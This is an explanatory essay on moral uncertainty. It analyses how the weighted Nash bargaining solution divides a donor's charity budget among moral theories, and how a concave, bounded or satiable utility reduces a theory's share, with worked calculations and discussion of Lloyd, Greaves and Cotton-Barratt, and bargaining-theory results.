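# Cautious moral theories and subagents under Nash bargaining

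## Treating moral theories and subagents as bargainers

Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about which moral theory is correct, and it can remain even when no doubt about the facts does. In *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, Lloyd describes a donor who must decide how to divide a fixed charity budget. She has 60% credence in (assigns a 60% probability to) a theory on which global health charities are by far the best use of her money, and 40% credence in a theory on which charities that benefit future generations are the best use. The two theories agree about everything else in her life. She already knows what each gift would achieve, so more evidence about malaria or the climate would not help her decide.

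A natural first answer is 60/40. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, defend that answer and point out that large philanthropists already act on something like it. Their main example is Open Philanthropy, which makes grants on behalf of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna and divides its money among several "worldviews". It is hard to find a general rule that gives 60/40 here and sensible answers elsewhere. One candidate treats the two theories as parties to a negotiation and chooses the settlement given by the Nash bargaining solution, a standard result in economics. That settlement depends on how each theory ranks gambles, which matters a good deal for theories that are cautious about risk.

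The donor is asking what it makes sense to do given her moral doubts. If the health theory is true, then in one sense she ought to give everything to global health, but she can't use that advice because she doesn't know whether the theory is true. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, compare her with someone who reasonably packs waterproofs for a day that turns out dry. Some philosophers deny that doubt about morality works like doubt about the weather, and hold that a person ought to do what the true theory requires, whatever her doubts. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt set that dispute aside and ask what a good rule for acting under moral uncertainty would look like, if there is one.

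### Utility, risk and scale

The choiceworthiness of an option is how strongly a moral theory favours it, measured on that theory's own scale. To put numbers on it, philosophers use expected utility theory, borrowed from economics, and look at how the moral theory ranks gambles. If those rankings satisfy a short list of consistency conditions, due to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, we can give every outcome a number, its utility, so that the moral theory ranks each gamble by the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities. For example, a fifty-fifty gamble between outcomes with utilities of 8 and 4 has a utility of 6. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt take a theory's choiceworthiness to be its utility in this sense. Lloyd warns that these utilities represent how a theory ranks gambles, and that equal steps in utility need not mark equal steps in the strength of anyone's moral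 reasons.

A theory's attitude to risk depends on the shape of its utility function. If h is the fraction of the budget that goes to global health, and the health theory's utility is simply h, then a coin toss between the whole budget and nothing has an expected utility of 0.5, the same as half the budget for certain. If the utility is instead the square root of h, the coin toss still has an expected utility of 0.5, but a quarter of the budget for certain is now equally good, and half for certain is much better. This is because each addition to the budget adds less utility than the one before. The first half of the budget adds about 0.71, and the second half adds only about 0.29. A utility function with this shape is called concave, and in expected utility theory, being risk-averse just means having a concave utility function.

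A theory's rankings determine its utilities only up to a choice of zero and unit, just as the same temperatures can be recorded in Celsius or Fahrenheit. But those two scales measure the same quantity, whereas it is unclear what would make one unit of one moral theory's utility equal to one unit, or fifty, of another's.

Lloyd uses a case from earlier work by Brian Hedden and William MacAskill to show how bad this can get. Total utilitarianism ranks outcomes by the sum of happiness, and average utilitarianism ranks them by happiness per person. Suppose one unit of total happiness equals one unit of average happiness, and a change raises the population from 6 billion to 24 billion while halving the average. If everyone starts with one unit, the total rises by 6 billion and the average falls by a half, so the change matters 12 billion times more on the total view, which nobody believes. A much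 larger exchange rate would avoid this result but produce absurd results in other cases, where the average view would overwhelm the total view.

Some theories seem easier to compare, such as two versions of utilitarianism that differ only over whether animals count. Both seem to give a human life the same value, and MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord use such pairs to argue that comparison across theories is possible. Lloyd is not persuaded even by these pairs, because he thinks one could equally well hold that the humans-only version gives each human life more value. The dispute is unresolved, but a rule that needs a common scale will at best be hard to apply to a donor whose theories differ greatly.

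### Two standard answers

The simplest rule is to follow one's favourite theory, the one with the highest credence. Under this rule, the donor gives everything to global health. The rule needs no common scale, but what it recommends depends on how one counts theories. Suppose the donor's 60% is split evenly between two variants, one that counts deaths averted and one that counts years of healthy life. Both favour giving the money to the same clinics, but her favourite theory is now the one about future generations, at 40%, so the entire budget goes there instead. In Lloyd's more extreme example, ninety-eight theories with 1% credence each agree on what is best, but the rule follows a ninety-ninth theory that disagrees with them because it has 2%.

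One possible fix is to choose the favourite option, the act most likely to be best after adding up the credences of all the theories that rank it first. The donor's money then goes back to global health, but all of it goes there, even if the credences favour global health by only 51 to 49.

The more popular rule in the literature is maximising expected choiceworthiness, which handles doubt about morality as expected utility theory handles doubt about facts. It weights each option's choiceworthiness on each theory by the credence in that theory, adds the results, and selects the option with the highest sum. Lloyd applies the rule to the donor, assuming that a dollar to each theory's preferred cause is five times as good on that theory as a dollar to the other, and that the two theories' scales match. With a budget of 100, giving everything to global health scores 0.6 × 500 + 0.4 × 100 = 340,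 giving everything to future generations scores 260, and a 60/40 split scores 308. All the money goes to global health again because the utilities are linear, so each dollar shifted towards health raises the total by the same small amount. Kaczmarek and colleagues conclude that this rule recommends a proportional split only by coincidence, for instance when the returns to each cause happen to diminish at the right rate.

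The problem with the rule is that it assumes the two theories' scales match. Doubling every number on the future-generations theory doesn't change how that theory ranks options or gambles, but giving everything to future generations now scores 460, against 380 for global health. The recommendation switches at a factor of 1.5. Where the whole budget goes therefore depends on an exchange rate that neither theory provides.

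### The bargaining model

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt compare someone torn between moral theories to a group whose members disagree but have to act together, a situation economists have long studied. The players in their model are the theories in which the decision-maker has some credence. Each player has a utility function and a weight equal to the decision-maker's credence in that theory. The available options include lotteries over other options, so a settlement can mix them. The model also has a disagreement point, which lists the utility each player would have if bargaining failed.

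When people bargain, the disagreement point is a matter of fact. If a union and an employer cannot agree, there is a strike, and both have some idea what it would cost them. The disagreement point rules out any settlement that leaves a player worse off than no deal. It also sets bargaining strength, since a player with little to gain from agreement can more easily hold out. Moral theories do not literally negotiate, so nothing in particular happens when they "fail to agree". Greaves and Cotton-Barratt accept this and treat the disagreement point as something to choose, with the aim of getting a sensible rule. The easiest choice to work with is the anti-utopia point, which gives every player the lowest utility that any available option would give it. Usually no available option produces this outcome, because no single option is worst for everybody. Alternatives include a lottery over which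 theory gets to decide alone, and the choice of disagreement point can change which option the rule selects.

Given all this, the rule is to choose the option that maximises the product

(u₁ − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂ − d₂)^p₂ × … × (uₙ − dₙ)^pₙ

where uᵢ is the utility of the option on theory i, dᵢ is that theory's utility at the disagreement point, and pᵢ is the credence in it. Each bracket is a gain over disagreement, and the credences enter as exponents. This is the weighted (or asymmetric) Nash solution.

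The case for maximising a product comes from John Nash's 1950 paper, which set out four conditions that a reasonable settlement should meet. The outcome must not depend on the zero and unit chosen for any player's utility. No available alternative may be better for one player and at least as good for all the others. Players with the same utility function and disagreement utility must end up with the same utility. Finally, removing a losing option must not change the winner. Nash proved that maximising the product of the gains, without exponents, is the only rule that meets all four. Kaczmarek and colleagues illustrate the rule with two options, one giving each of two players a gain of 4 and the other giving gains of 2 and 6. The gains add up to 8 either way, but the products are 16 and 12, so the even division wins.

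The condition about the choice of unit is the reason to use the method here. Doubling the numbers on the future-generations theory multiplies the product for every option by the same constant, so the best option stays the best. The same doubling redirected the donor's whole budget under expected choiceworthiness, but it has no effect under this rule. The donor can therefore use the rule without deciding how a unit on one theory compares with a unit on the other.

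Unequal weights violate the symmetry condition. The donor's two theories have mirror-image utilities, so symmetry would require a 50/50 split whatever her credences were. Such equal treatment is appealing in ordinary bargaining, but it would be unacceptable for moral uncertainty, because a theory with 1% credence would get as much as one with 99%. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt therefore drop symmetry and keep the other three conditions. Those conditions don't determine the weights, so setting the weights equal to credences is a further decision, though an obvious one to try.

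The model also requires every theory to rank gambles as expected utility theory does, which excludes, for example, a theory that judges a gamble only by its worst possible outcome. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call the requirement awkward and say they do not know how to relax it. Lloyd considers it a serious objection to the whole approach, since a donor may well have some credence in such a theory.

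### Splitting a theory into copies

Using credences as exponents also avoids the counting problem that defeated the favourite-theory rule. In the earlier example, the donor's 60% credence in the health theory divides into two variants with 30% each. Suppose the variants rank every option and every gamble alike. If x is the gain on either variant, together they contribute x^0.3 × x^0.3 = x^0.6 to the product, the same as the undivided theory, so the budget does not change. The same holds for any number of copies and any division of the credence among them.

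This result depends on the exponents. Under Nash's original rule, each player counts once, so a theory that enters as two players counts twice. With linear utilities and the anti-utopia point, two health players and one future-generations player would settle on two thirds for global health, whereas one player of each kind would settle on half. Applying the unweighted rule therefore requires knowing how many theories there really are, and there may be no good way to count moral theories.

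### The donor's answer

It remains to run the rule on the original case. On Lloyd's figures each theory's worst available outcome is the one in which all the money goes to the other cause, with a utility of 100. If a fraction h of the budget goes to global health, the gain on the health theory is 400h and the gain on the future-generations theory is 400(1 − h). The 400s factor out, and what remains to maximise is

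h^0.6 × (1 − h)^0.4

The logarithm, 0.6 log h + 0.4 log(1 − h), peaks at the same h and is easier to work with. At the peak, a small shift of money raises one term by as much as it lowers the other, so 0.6/h = 0.4/(1 − h), which gives h = 0.6. The donor gives 60% to global health and 40% to future generations. With any other credence p in the health theory, the same steps give h = p.

The following figures, calculated for illustration, set the two rules side by side.

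| Share to global health | Weighted Nash product | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 260 |
| 50% | 0.500 | 300 |
| 60% | 0.510 | 308 |
| 70% | 0.499 | 316 |
| 90% | 0.374 | 332 |
| 100% | 0 | 340 |

The Nash product is fairly flat around its peak, so a 50/50 split does almost as well as 60/40. The product approaches zero when one theory is left with almost nothing. Expected choiceworthiness, by contrast, rises steadily all the way to the option where the product is zero.

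The budget splits 60/40 because the two theories are directly opposed, with every dollar gained by one cause lost to the other at a constant rate. Adding another option can change the result. Suppose a third charity trains clinics to catch new epidemics early, and each theory values a dollar there at 70% of a dollar to its own favourite, measured from that theory's worst outcome. Giving everything to this charity yields a weighted product of 0.7, compared with 0.51 for the 60/40 split, so it receives the whole budget. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt work through an example with these numbers and find that the compromise is chosen for any credence between 30% and 70%.

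When utilities are linear, a sure 60/40 split has the same utility under each theory as a lottery with a 60% chance that global health gets everything and a 40% chance that future generations do. The Nash rule is therefore indifferent between the split and the lottery, which seems odd. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people drawn to splitting would be just as happy with the lottery. They conclude that either the theories those people have in mind do not have linear utilities, or splitting is no better than going all in, even if it feels better. One might reply that if thousands of donors each used the lottery, the money would be divided close to 60/40 overall. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt answer that this introduces a problem about coordinating many donors before solving the problem of one donor's doubt. Lloyd is not sure he finds the indifference implausible.

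This consideration helped lead Greaves and Cotton-Barratt to tentatively prefer a version of expected choiceworthiness in their draft, but the journal version, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2024), leaves the contest open. The first half of their dilemma matters here. If a donor finds the sure split better than the die according to the theories themselves, then at least one of those theories has a concave utility function. The straight-line case would then be a poor guide to the people who find 60/40 attractive.

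The formula also applies outside moral philosophy. A designer might build an AI system from several subagents, each representing one value, such as helping the user or avoiding harm, while the system has to take a single action. If each subagent has a utility function, a weight and a disagreement utility, the system can choose the action that maximizes the same product. The weights then express the designer's priorities instead of anyone's credences, but the mathematics is the same. We can call anything that takes part in such a bargain a component, whether it is a moral theory, a value or a subagent.

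So far, both of the donor's components have had linear utilities, and credence alone has determined the shares. If the health theory becomes risk-averse while the credences, budget and disagreement point stay the same, does global health still get 60%?

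## How a concave utility lowers a component's share

If the health theory's utility is the square root of h, the share of the budget that goes to global health, the weighted Nash solution gives global health about 43%. Using the square root changes only how the theory ranks gambles. The donor is as confident in the theory as before, and the theory ranks sure divisions of the money in the same order, because more for global health is still better.

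To see why the share falls, take the logarithm of the Nash product again. Let u(h) be the health theory's utility, v(1 − h) the future-generations theory's utility, and d₁ and d₂ their utilities at the disagreement point. The logarithm is

p log(u(h) − d₁) + (1 − p) log(v(1 − h) − d₂)

Moving a little money to global health raises the first term at the rate p × u′/(u − d₁), where u′ is marginal utility, the extra utility per extra unit of budget. It lowers the second term at the rate (1 − p) × v′/(v − d₂). At the best division these rates are equal, as in the linear case. The same reasoning applies to any number of components, as long as their utilities are smooth and each depends only on that component's own share of the budget. At the solution,

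pᵢ × uᵢ′ / (uᵢ − dᵢ)

has the same value for every component.

The fraction u′/(u − d) is the rate at which a component's gain grows in percentage terms. Suppose global health has 60% of the budget and receives one more percentage point. If the health theory's utility is linear, its gain rises from 0.60 to 0.61, or 1.7%, but if its utility is the square root, its gain rises from 0.775 to 0.781, or only 0.8%. The Nash rule compares percentage increases weighted by credence, so an extra dollar for global health counts about half as much under the square root as under linear utility. Money therefore moves to the other cause until an extra dollar produces the same weighted percentage increase for both.

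### Fear of ruin

The economists Robert Aumann and Mordecai Kurz called the reciprocal of this fraction, (u − d)/u′, the fear of ruin. The name comes from a gamble in which someone who already has a share x tries for a slightly larger share, x + ε, but has a small probability q of ending up at the disagreement point instead. The expected loss is about q × (u − d) and the expected gain is about ε × u′, so the gamble is worth taking only if q is below ε divided by the fear of ruin.

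For example, to gain one more percentage point of the budget, a bargainer with linear utility who has half the budget would accept up to a 2% chance of losing it all. A bargainer with square-root utility would accept only about a 1% chance.

The Nash solution makes each component's fear of ruin proportional to its credence, so components with equal credences must have equal fears of ruin. When utility is concave, fear of ruin grows with the share, because there is more to lose and each addition is worth less. If one of two components with equal credences has a higher fear of ruin at every share, it therefore gets less of the budget. For two such components, one with square-root utility gets one third and one with linear utility gets two thirds. At that division, both would accept about a 1.5% chance of ruin for another percentage point of the budget.

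A concave component can never get more than its credence against a linear rival if each component's disagreement utility is what it would get from no money. In that case, a linear component's fear of ruin equals its share. A concave component's fear of ruin is at least its share, because its average utility per dollar is at least as high as the marginal utility of the next dollar. If the concave component has credence p and share x, the balance condition then implies that x/p is at most (1 − x)/(1 − p), so x is at most p.

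### How large the effect is

Power utilities make the size of the effect easy to calculate. Let the health theory's utility be h^a, with a between 0 and 1, and let the other theory stay linear, with both disagreement utilities at zero. The product to maximise is

h^(pa) × (1 − h)^(1 − p)

and the balance condition is pa/h = (1 − p)/(1 − h), which gives

h = pa / (pa + 1 − p)

The exponent a multiplies the credence. A theory with 60% credence and square-root utility therefore gets the same share of the budget as a linear theory with 43% credence. The donor would need 75% credence in the theory for its cause to get 60% of the budget.

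The table gives values calculated for illustration. The second column shows the attitude to risk that each exponent implies, measured by the guaranteed share of the budget that the theory ranks equal to a coin toss between the whole budget and nothing.

| Exponent a | Sure share as good as the coin toss | Share at 50% credence | Share at 60% credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (linear) | 50% | 50% | 60% |
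| 0.75 | 40% | 43% | 53% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 33% | 43% |
| 0.25 | 6% | 20% | 27% |
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 9% | 13% |

A theory with an exponent of 0.1 is extremely cautious and loses most of its share. Even a moderately cautious theory, with an exponent of 0.75 and 60% credence, loses seven percentage points.

If both theories have the same exponent, it cancels and the division returns to 60/40. A component's share therefore depends on how cautious it is relative to the others. With more than two components, each one's share is its credence times its exponent, divided by the sum of these products. Suppose the credences are 40%, 30% and 30%, and only the first component has square-root utility. The first then gets 25% and the others get 37.5% each. The money the first loses goes to the others in proportion to their credences.

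### Lloyd's objection

Lloyd uses the same pair of utilities, square-root for health and linear for future generations, to argue against the Nash rule. He mainly uses the random dictator point, meaning that if the theories fail to agree, a lottery gives the whole budget to global health with probability 60% and to future generations with probability 40%.

The health theory assigns this lottery a utility of 0.6, the same as a sure 36% of the budget, since the square root of 0.36 is 0.6. It therefore ranks any sure share above 36% as better than disagreement. The future-generations theory is linear and ranks the lottery equal to a sure 40% for its own cause, so it ranks a division at least as high as the lottery only if global health gets 60% or less. Both theories therefore rank any division that gives global health between 36% and 60% at least as high as the lottery. If both theories were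 linear, only a division that gives global health exactly 60% would meet this condition.

Within the range, the Nash rule maximises

(√h − 0.6)^0.6 × (0.6 − h)^0.4

which peaks just below h = 0.5. Lloyd accordingly reports that global health gets only half of the money. He adds that the anti-utopia point has the same implication. It does rule out the 60/40 split, but the share it gives global health is 3/7, the 43% above, rather than a half.

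Lloyd concludes that bargainers get less the more risk-averse they are, and he sees no reason why the right division of the donor's money should depend on risk aversion. He wants a rule that gives 60/40 in this case whatever the two theories' attitudes to risk. His own proposal does this by starting each theory with a share of the budget equal to its credence.

How much this counts against the Nash rule depends on how good the case for 60/40 is. Lloyd considers the worry that its appeal is just a bias. Investors who can choose between four bond funds and one stock fund often put four fifths of their savings into bonds, while similar investors with one bond fund and four stock funds often put four fifths into stocks. They seem to spread their money over whatever funds are offered. Lloyd replies that his intuition about the donor survives reflection much better than any similar intuition about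 investments, but this won't persuade someone who doesn't share the intuition. His complaint about risk aversion is harder to dismiss, because even a reader with no attachment to 60/40 can ask why the division should change when the only difference is how a theory ranks gambles that nobody is offering.

### The general theorem

The effect does not depend on the square root. Yakar Kannai published a version of the general result in 1977, and in 1981 Richard Kihlstrom, Alvin Roth and David Schmeidler published the version economists usually cite. In *Nash bargaining and risk aversion* (2016), Rausser and Simon restate it for two bargainers dividing a fixed amount. Each bargainer's utility depends only on their own portion, is smooth and strictly concave, and satisfies the conditions of expected utility theory. If they disagree, both are certain to get nothing.

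The theorem is that if someone more risk-averse replaces one of the bargainers, while the opponent and the disagreement outcome stay the same, the opponent does better under the Nash solution and the new bargainer gets a smaller portion than the old one did. "More risk-averse" means that the new bargainer's utility function is an increasing, strictly concave function of the old one's. Equivalently, for every gamble, the new bargainer would accept a smaller sure amount instead of the gamble than the old one would.

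The proof takes only a few lines. Let u be the old utility and k(u) the new one, with both set to zero at disagreement. The new bargainer's marginal gain in log utility is

k′(u) × u′ / k(u)

Because k is strictly concave and starts at zero, its average slope up to any point is greater than its slope at that point. That is, k(u)/u > k′(u), so k′(u)/k(u) < 1/u. The new marginal gain is therefore smaller than the old one, u′/u, at every share. At the old solution, the old marginal gain equaled the opponent's. The new one is smaller, so moving some money to the opponent increases the product. Since the logarithm of the product is concave and has a single peak, the new solution gives the opponent more money than the old one did.

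The argument also holds with unequal credences, because each credence would multiply its component's marginal gain both before and after the change. It holds too when the opponent's utility is linear, as in the donor's case. So when two components have equal credences, the more risk-averse one gets less than half.

The theorem requires the possible agreements and the disagreement outcome to be riskless. *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes* (Roth and Rothblum, 1982) shows that risk aversion can be an advantage when an agreement might leave a bargainer worse off than disagreement would.

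### Which kind of caution matters

The proof compares utility at the old solution with utility at disagreement, so it depends only on utility between those two points. Rausser and Simon show that a bargainer who becomes more averse to gambles over outcomes no better than the old settlement will get less, whatever their attitude to gambles over better outcomes. Greater aversion only to gambles over better outcomes has no systematic effect on the Nash solution.

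Two variants of the donor's health theory illustrate the difference, both with the anti-utopia point and 60% credence. Suppose each dollar for global health adds the same utility up to 60% of the budget, and half as much beyond that. The theory is then averse to some gambles, but global health still gets 60%. Suppose instead that each dollar of the first 30% adds twice as much utility as later dollars, perhaps because it pays for the most important clinics. The theory is then neutral about every gamble in which global health is sure to get at least 30%, but its share falls to 48%. This is because, at any share above 30%, it has more utility to lose from ruin than if every dollar added the same utility, but gains no more from an extra dollar.

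In extreme cases, greater caution does not mean a smaller share. If the health theory gets 99% of its possible utility from the first 1% of the budget, and the rest accrues evenly over the other 99%, global health gets 1% of the money. The square-root theory gets 43%, even though it is more averse to every gamble whose outcomes all lie above 1% of the budget. Rausser and Simon prove more generally that, for a given bargainer and any sufficiently small cut-off, there is another bargainer who is more averse to all gambles above the cut-off but gets more against every opponent.

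They present this as evidence that the link between risk aversion and weak bargaining is unreliable. It is unreliable if "risk-averse" means averse to nearly all gambles. Fear of ruin predicts weak bargaining much more reliably, because that relation follows directly from the balance condition. To predict which moral theories will lose resources, it is therefore better to look at how much of a theory's utility a modest share secures, and how little the next dollar adds, than at the theory's general reputation for caution.

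### Bargaining with a risk of breakdown

It is strange that attitudes to risk affect the division, since the donor chooses a sure split of her money. Volij and Winter (2002), in *On risk aversion and bargaining outcomes*, raise the same puzzle about ordinary bargaining. When two risk-averse people divide a dollar, the Nash solution is a sure division, so one might expect their attitudes to risk to be irrelevant.

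Volij and Winter describe the Nash solution as a tax. If we scale both bargainers' utilities to run from 0 to 1, half of the dollar gives a linear bargainer a utility of 0.5 and a square-root bargainer a utility of 0.71. The square-root bargainer looks better off with the same money, so the Nash solution, which favours equality, transfers some of it to the linear bargainer. This description is accurate, but it does not explain why anyone would agree to pay the tax.

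The usual explanation is that negotiations can fail. Neither side knows for sure what the other will do, which Roth called "strategic risk," so each sees some chance of ending up with nothing. The more cautious side concedes more to avoid that. Volij and Winter object that these probabilities aren't in Nash's model and so can hardly explain its results.

Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, answer this objection by analysing a game in which the risk is explicit. Two people take turns proposing a division. If the other accepts, they get that division. If the other refuses, negotiations break down with probability q and both get nothing; otherwise the person who refused proposes next.

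In equilibrium, each proposer offers just enough to make accepting as good as refusing. Write A₁ and A₂ for the two bargainers' utilities from the first bargainer's proposal, and B₁ and B₂ for their utilities from the second bargainer's proposal, with disagreement at zero. Then

B₁ = (1 − q) × A₁ and A₂ = (1 − q) × B₂

*Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) gives these equations for a related game in which delay lowers the players' payoffs, with a discount factor for each player in place of 1 − q. The first proposal's Nash product is A₁ × A₂ = (1 − q) × A₁ × B₂, which by the other equation equals B₁ × B₂, the Nash product of the second proposal. As q shrinks, the two proposals move closer together. Since they have equal products and lie on opposite sides of the peak, they can only meet at the peak, which is the Nash solution.

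Suppose the first bargainer has square-root utility and the second has linear utility. With a 10% chance of breakdown after each refusal, the first bargainer gets 37% when making the opening proposal and 30% when the second makes it. With a 1% chance, the shares are 33.7% and 33.0%. Both approach one third as the chance goes to zero, whereas two bargainers with linear utility would approach an even split.

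Fear of ruin has a literal meaning in this game, because each refusal risks ending up with nothing for the chance of a slightly better deal. The person with the higher fear of ruin stops refusing sooner. Rasmusen builds another bargaining model on the related idea that the person with the larger share loses more from a breakdown and so has less reason to be tough. A linear bargainer doesn't end up with everything because, as their share grows, they stand to lose more by holding out.

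The explanation is less reliable when the pressure to agree comes from delay. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky show that the outcome of this version also approaches the Nash solution as the loss from delay becomes negligible. But *On Risk Aversion in the Rubinstein Bargaining Game* derives exact solutions for a common family of utility functions with a constant discount rate, and finds that risk aversion can increase a bargainer's payoff. So whether caution weakens a real negotiator may depend on details that the Nash formula leaves out.

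### Does the explanation apply to moral theories?

There is no chance that the money will disappear if the donor spends another evening thinking. So although the breakdown game explains why a cautious person might settle for a third of a dollar, it gives the donor no reason to treat one of her moral theories as if it were in that person's position.

Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein aim to predict what rational bargainers will agree on, and they say their theory has "only peripheral relevance" to what a just agreement is or how a reasonable arbiter would settle a dispute. The donor's position is much more like the arbiter's. She has to decide how much each theory should count, and she doesn't have to reproduce what would happen if the theories could threaten one another.

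The random dictator point gives the explanation somewhat more substance, because she really could roll a die and let the winning theory decide. A sure half of the budget is better for the health theory than that lottery, and it is reasonable to give up some expected money for certainty. But this helps only if she would roll the die without a bargain, because if she wouldn't, the health theory gives up money to avoid a risk it never faced.

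The weights raise another difficulty, because bargaining power in the game with costly delay comes from patience. If both bargainers have linear utility, the first one's share approaches r₂/(r₁ + r₂) as the time between offers shrinks, where r₁ and r₂ are their discount rates. To give global health 60%, the future-generations theory would have to discount delay one and a half times as fast as the health theory. The donor's credences are unrelated to patience, so even where the game produces the right exponents, they don't come from the credences.

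A better defence of the Nash rule replaces the story about negotiations with Nash's conditions, which support maximising a product without reference to breakdown. On this defence, the rule depends on attitudes to risk because its only inputs are the utilities of the available options, which partly reflect those attitudes. It has no separate input for amounts of money, so it cannot distinguish half of the budget on a square-root theory from 71% on a linear one when both utility scales run from 0 to 1.

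Nash had a good reason to rely on attitudes to risk. When two people divide a dollar, each prefers more to less, and those preferences alone cannot determine who gets how much. As Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein recount, economists used to attribute the rest to a vague "bargaining ability", which Nash replaced with attitudes to risk. The donor, however, already has credences, which suggest a division without them. It takes a further argument to show that attitudes to risk should change that division.

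One such argument is that a concave utility may represent diminishing value. Perhaps the first clinics save many lives and later ones save few, so the last dollars matter less by the health theory's own standards. Moving some of those dollars to the other cause then seems reasonable. But the same square root could describe a theory on which every dollar does equal good and which is cautious only when outcomes are uncertain. Lloyd's warning that such utilities need not measure the strength of moral reasons is therefore important. On the second interpretation, the health theory still loses 17 percentage points, even though the donor's division is certain and so gives no reason for caution.

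Volij and Winter's main result separates these two interpretations. They replace expected utility with Menahem Yaari's theory, in which money has constant marginal value and risk-averse people give bad outcomes extra weight when evaluating a gamble. Two risk-averse bargainers of this kind each get half under the Nash solution, however cautious either of them is, but the more cautious one still does worse in the breakdown game. So the risk of breakdown no longer explains the Nash solution once caution is separated from diminishing value. The health theory's smaller share is therefore much easier to defend if its square root reflects diminishing value than if it reflects caution alone.

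## Bounded and satiable values, and whether a smaller share is a loss

On some theories, extra money eventually stops adding value. Suppose that, on one theory, the donor's only charitable duty is to house everyone who sleeps rough in her city, and that 30% of her budget would pay for this. Once everyone has a home, more money for the cause achieves nothing by the theory's standards. If she has 50% credence in the theory and the Nash rule gives it 30% of the money, its share is smaller than her credence in it, but a larger share would add nothing.

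Other cautious theories also get a share smaller than their credence, but would benefit from a larger one. One way a component can be cautious is for its utility to level off as its funding grows. Whether a smaller share is a loss then depends on how the utility levels off.

### Ceilings, satiation and curvature

Utility is bounded, or has a ceiling, if no amount of money could raise it past some level. It is satiable if some finite amount of money raises it to its highest level. It is curved over some range if each extra dollar in that range adds less utility than the one before.

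These features often occur together, but not always. The function 1 − e^(−10x), where x is the amount of money, gets ever closer to 1 without reaching it, so it has a ceiling but is not satiable. The square root is curved everywhere but has no ceiling. The housing theory is satiable, but if each dollar up to 30% of the budget houses the same number of people, its utility rises in a straight line up to that point and is flat beyond it.

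With a fixed budget, a ceiling on utility doesn't by itself affect how the money is split. Even a component with linear utility has a ceiling, because it can't get more than all the money. The Nash balance condition depends only on the value of the next dollar and the gain already secured, so a ceiling far above the agreement matters only if utility has already started to level off by that point.

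The following illustrative calculations all have two components with equal weights dividing a budget of 1, and one component's utility is linear in money. If the two don't agree, each gets the utility of having no money. In the first example, the other component has utility 1 − e^(−0.1x), where x is the money it receives. This utility has a ceiling of 1, but the whole budget would raise it only to about 0.095, and the function is almost straight over that range. The component therefore gets 49% of the budget, close to the 50% a linear component would get.

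The housing theory's utility is x/0.3 up to x = 0.3 and 1 after that. Up to 0.3, the Nash product is proportional to x(1 − x), which would keep rising until x = 0.5. Beyond 0.3, the product equals the rival's utility, 1 − x, which falls as x increases. The product therefore peaks at x = 0.3, where the housing theory is fully satisfied and the rival gets the other 0.7.

If housing everyone cost 60% of the budget instead, the product would peak at 0.5, before the flat part begins, and the theory would get the same half as a linear one. In general, a satiable theory gets either its credence or the amount that satisfies it, whichever is smaller. It can therefore still go unsatisfied if its credence is low. With 10% credence, the original housing theory would get 10% of the budget, a third of the cost of housing everyone.

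A theory's share is lower still if extra money becomes less valuable to it before the satiation point. Suppose the value of each extra dollar falls steadily from the first dollar and reaches zero at 30% of the budget, perhaps because the people in greatest need get homes first. The theory then gets 24% of the budget instead of 30%, although the satiation point is the same.

For a component with u = 1 − e^(−10x), the balance condition is

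10e^(−10x) / (1 − e^(−10x)) = 1 / (1 − x)

which simplifies to e^(10x) + 10x = 11. The solution is x ≈ 0.218, so the component gets about 22% of the budget. This is less than the square-root component's third, but it secures about 89% of the component's maximum utility.

### Money and satisfaction

A component's satisfaction can be measured by its gain over disagreement as a fraction of the largest gain the budget could give it. This fraction does not depend on the zero or unit of the utility scale. A component that is 89% satisfied is indifferent between its settlement and a gamble with an 89% chance of getting the whole budget and an 11% chance of getting nothing.

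| Component facing a linear rival | Share of budget | Own satisfaction | Rival's satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Satisfied at 0.3, straight until then | 30% | 100% | 70% |
| Satisfied at 0.3, curved until then | 24% | 96% | 76% |
| 1 − e^(−10x) | 22% | 89% | 78% |
| Square root | 33% | 58% | 67% |

The exponential component gets the smaller share of the money but is more satisfied than its rival. An even split would raise its satisfaction from 89% to 99% and cut the rival's from 78% to 50%. This component arguably gets less because more money would add little to its satisfaction.

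For the square-root component, by contrast, the smaller share is a real loss by its own ranking of gambles. It gets half as much money as its rival and is also less satisfied, at 58% against 67%. An even split would raise its satisfaction by 13 points, to 71%.

To use 58% and 67% to compare how well the two theories do, the donor has to assume that getting the whole budget matters equally on both. The Nash rule doesn't make this assumption or try to equalise the percentages. But the loss from 71% to 58% is within a single theory, so it doesn't depend on the assumption.

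The exponential and square-root components differ even more when the budget is bigger. If the budget grows tenfold, the exponential component's share falls from 22% to under 5%, but the amount it receives more than doubles, from 0.22 to 0.46, which leaves it 99% satisfied. The square-root component still gets a third of the money and is still only 58% satisfied. A very rich donor can therefore nearly satisfy a theory with limited aims by giving it a tiny percentage of the budget, while a much larger percentage leaves another theory far from satisfied.

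### Protection from large numbers

Bounded theories have an advantage under the Nash rule that they lack under some other rules, because the Nash solution does not depend on anyone's choice of unit. If we multiply all the linear rival's utilities by a billion, the exponential component still gets 22%.

Under expected choiceworthiness without rescaling, the split depends heavily on K. With equal credences, that rule compares the value of another dollar to the bounded theory, 10e^(−10x), with its value to the rival, K. If K is 1, the bounded theory gets 23% of the budget. If K is 10 or more, it gets nothing, because even its first dollar adds no more value than a dollar given to the rival. A theory whose utility can never exceed 1 will lose almost every such comparison with a theory whose utilities run into the millions.

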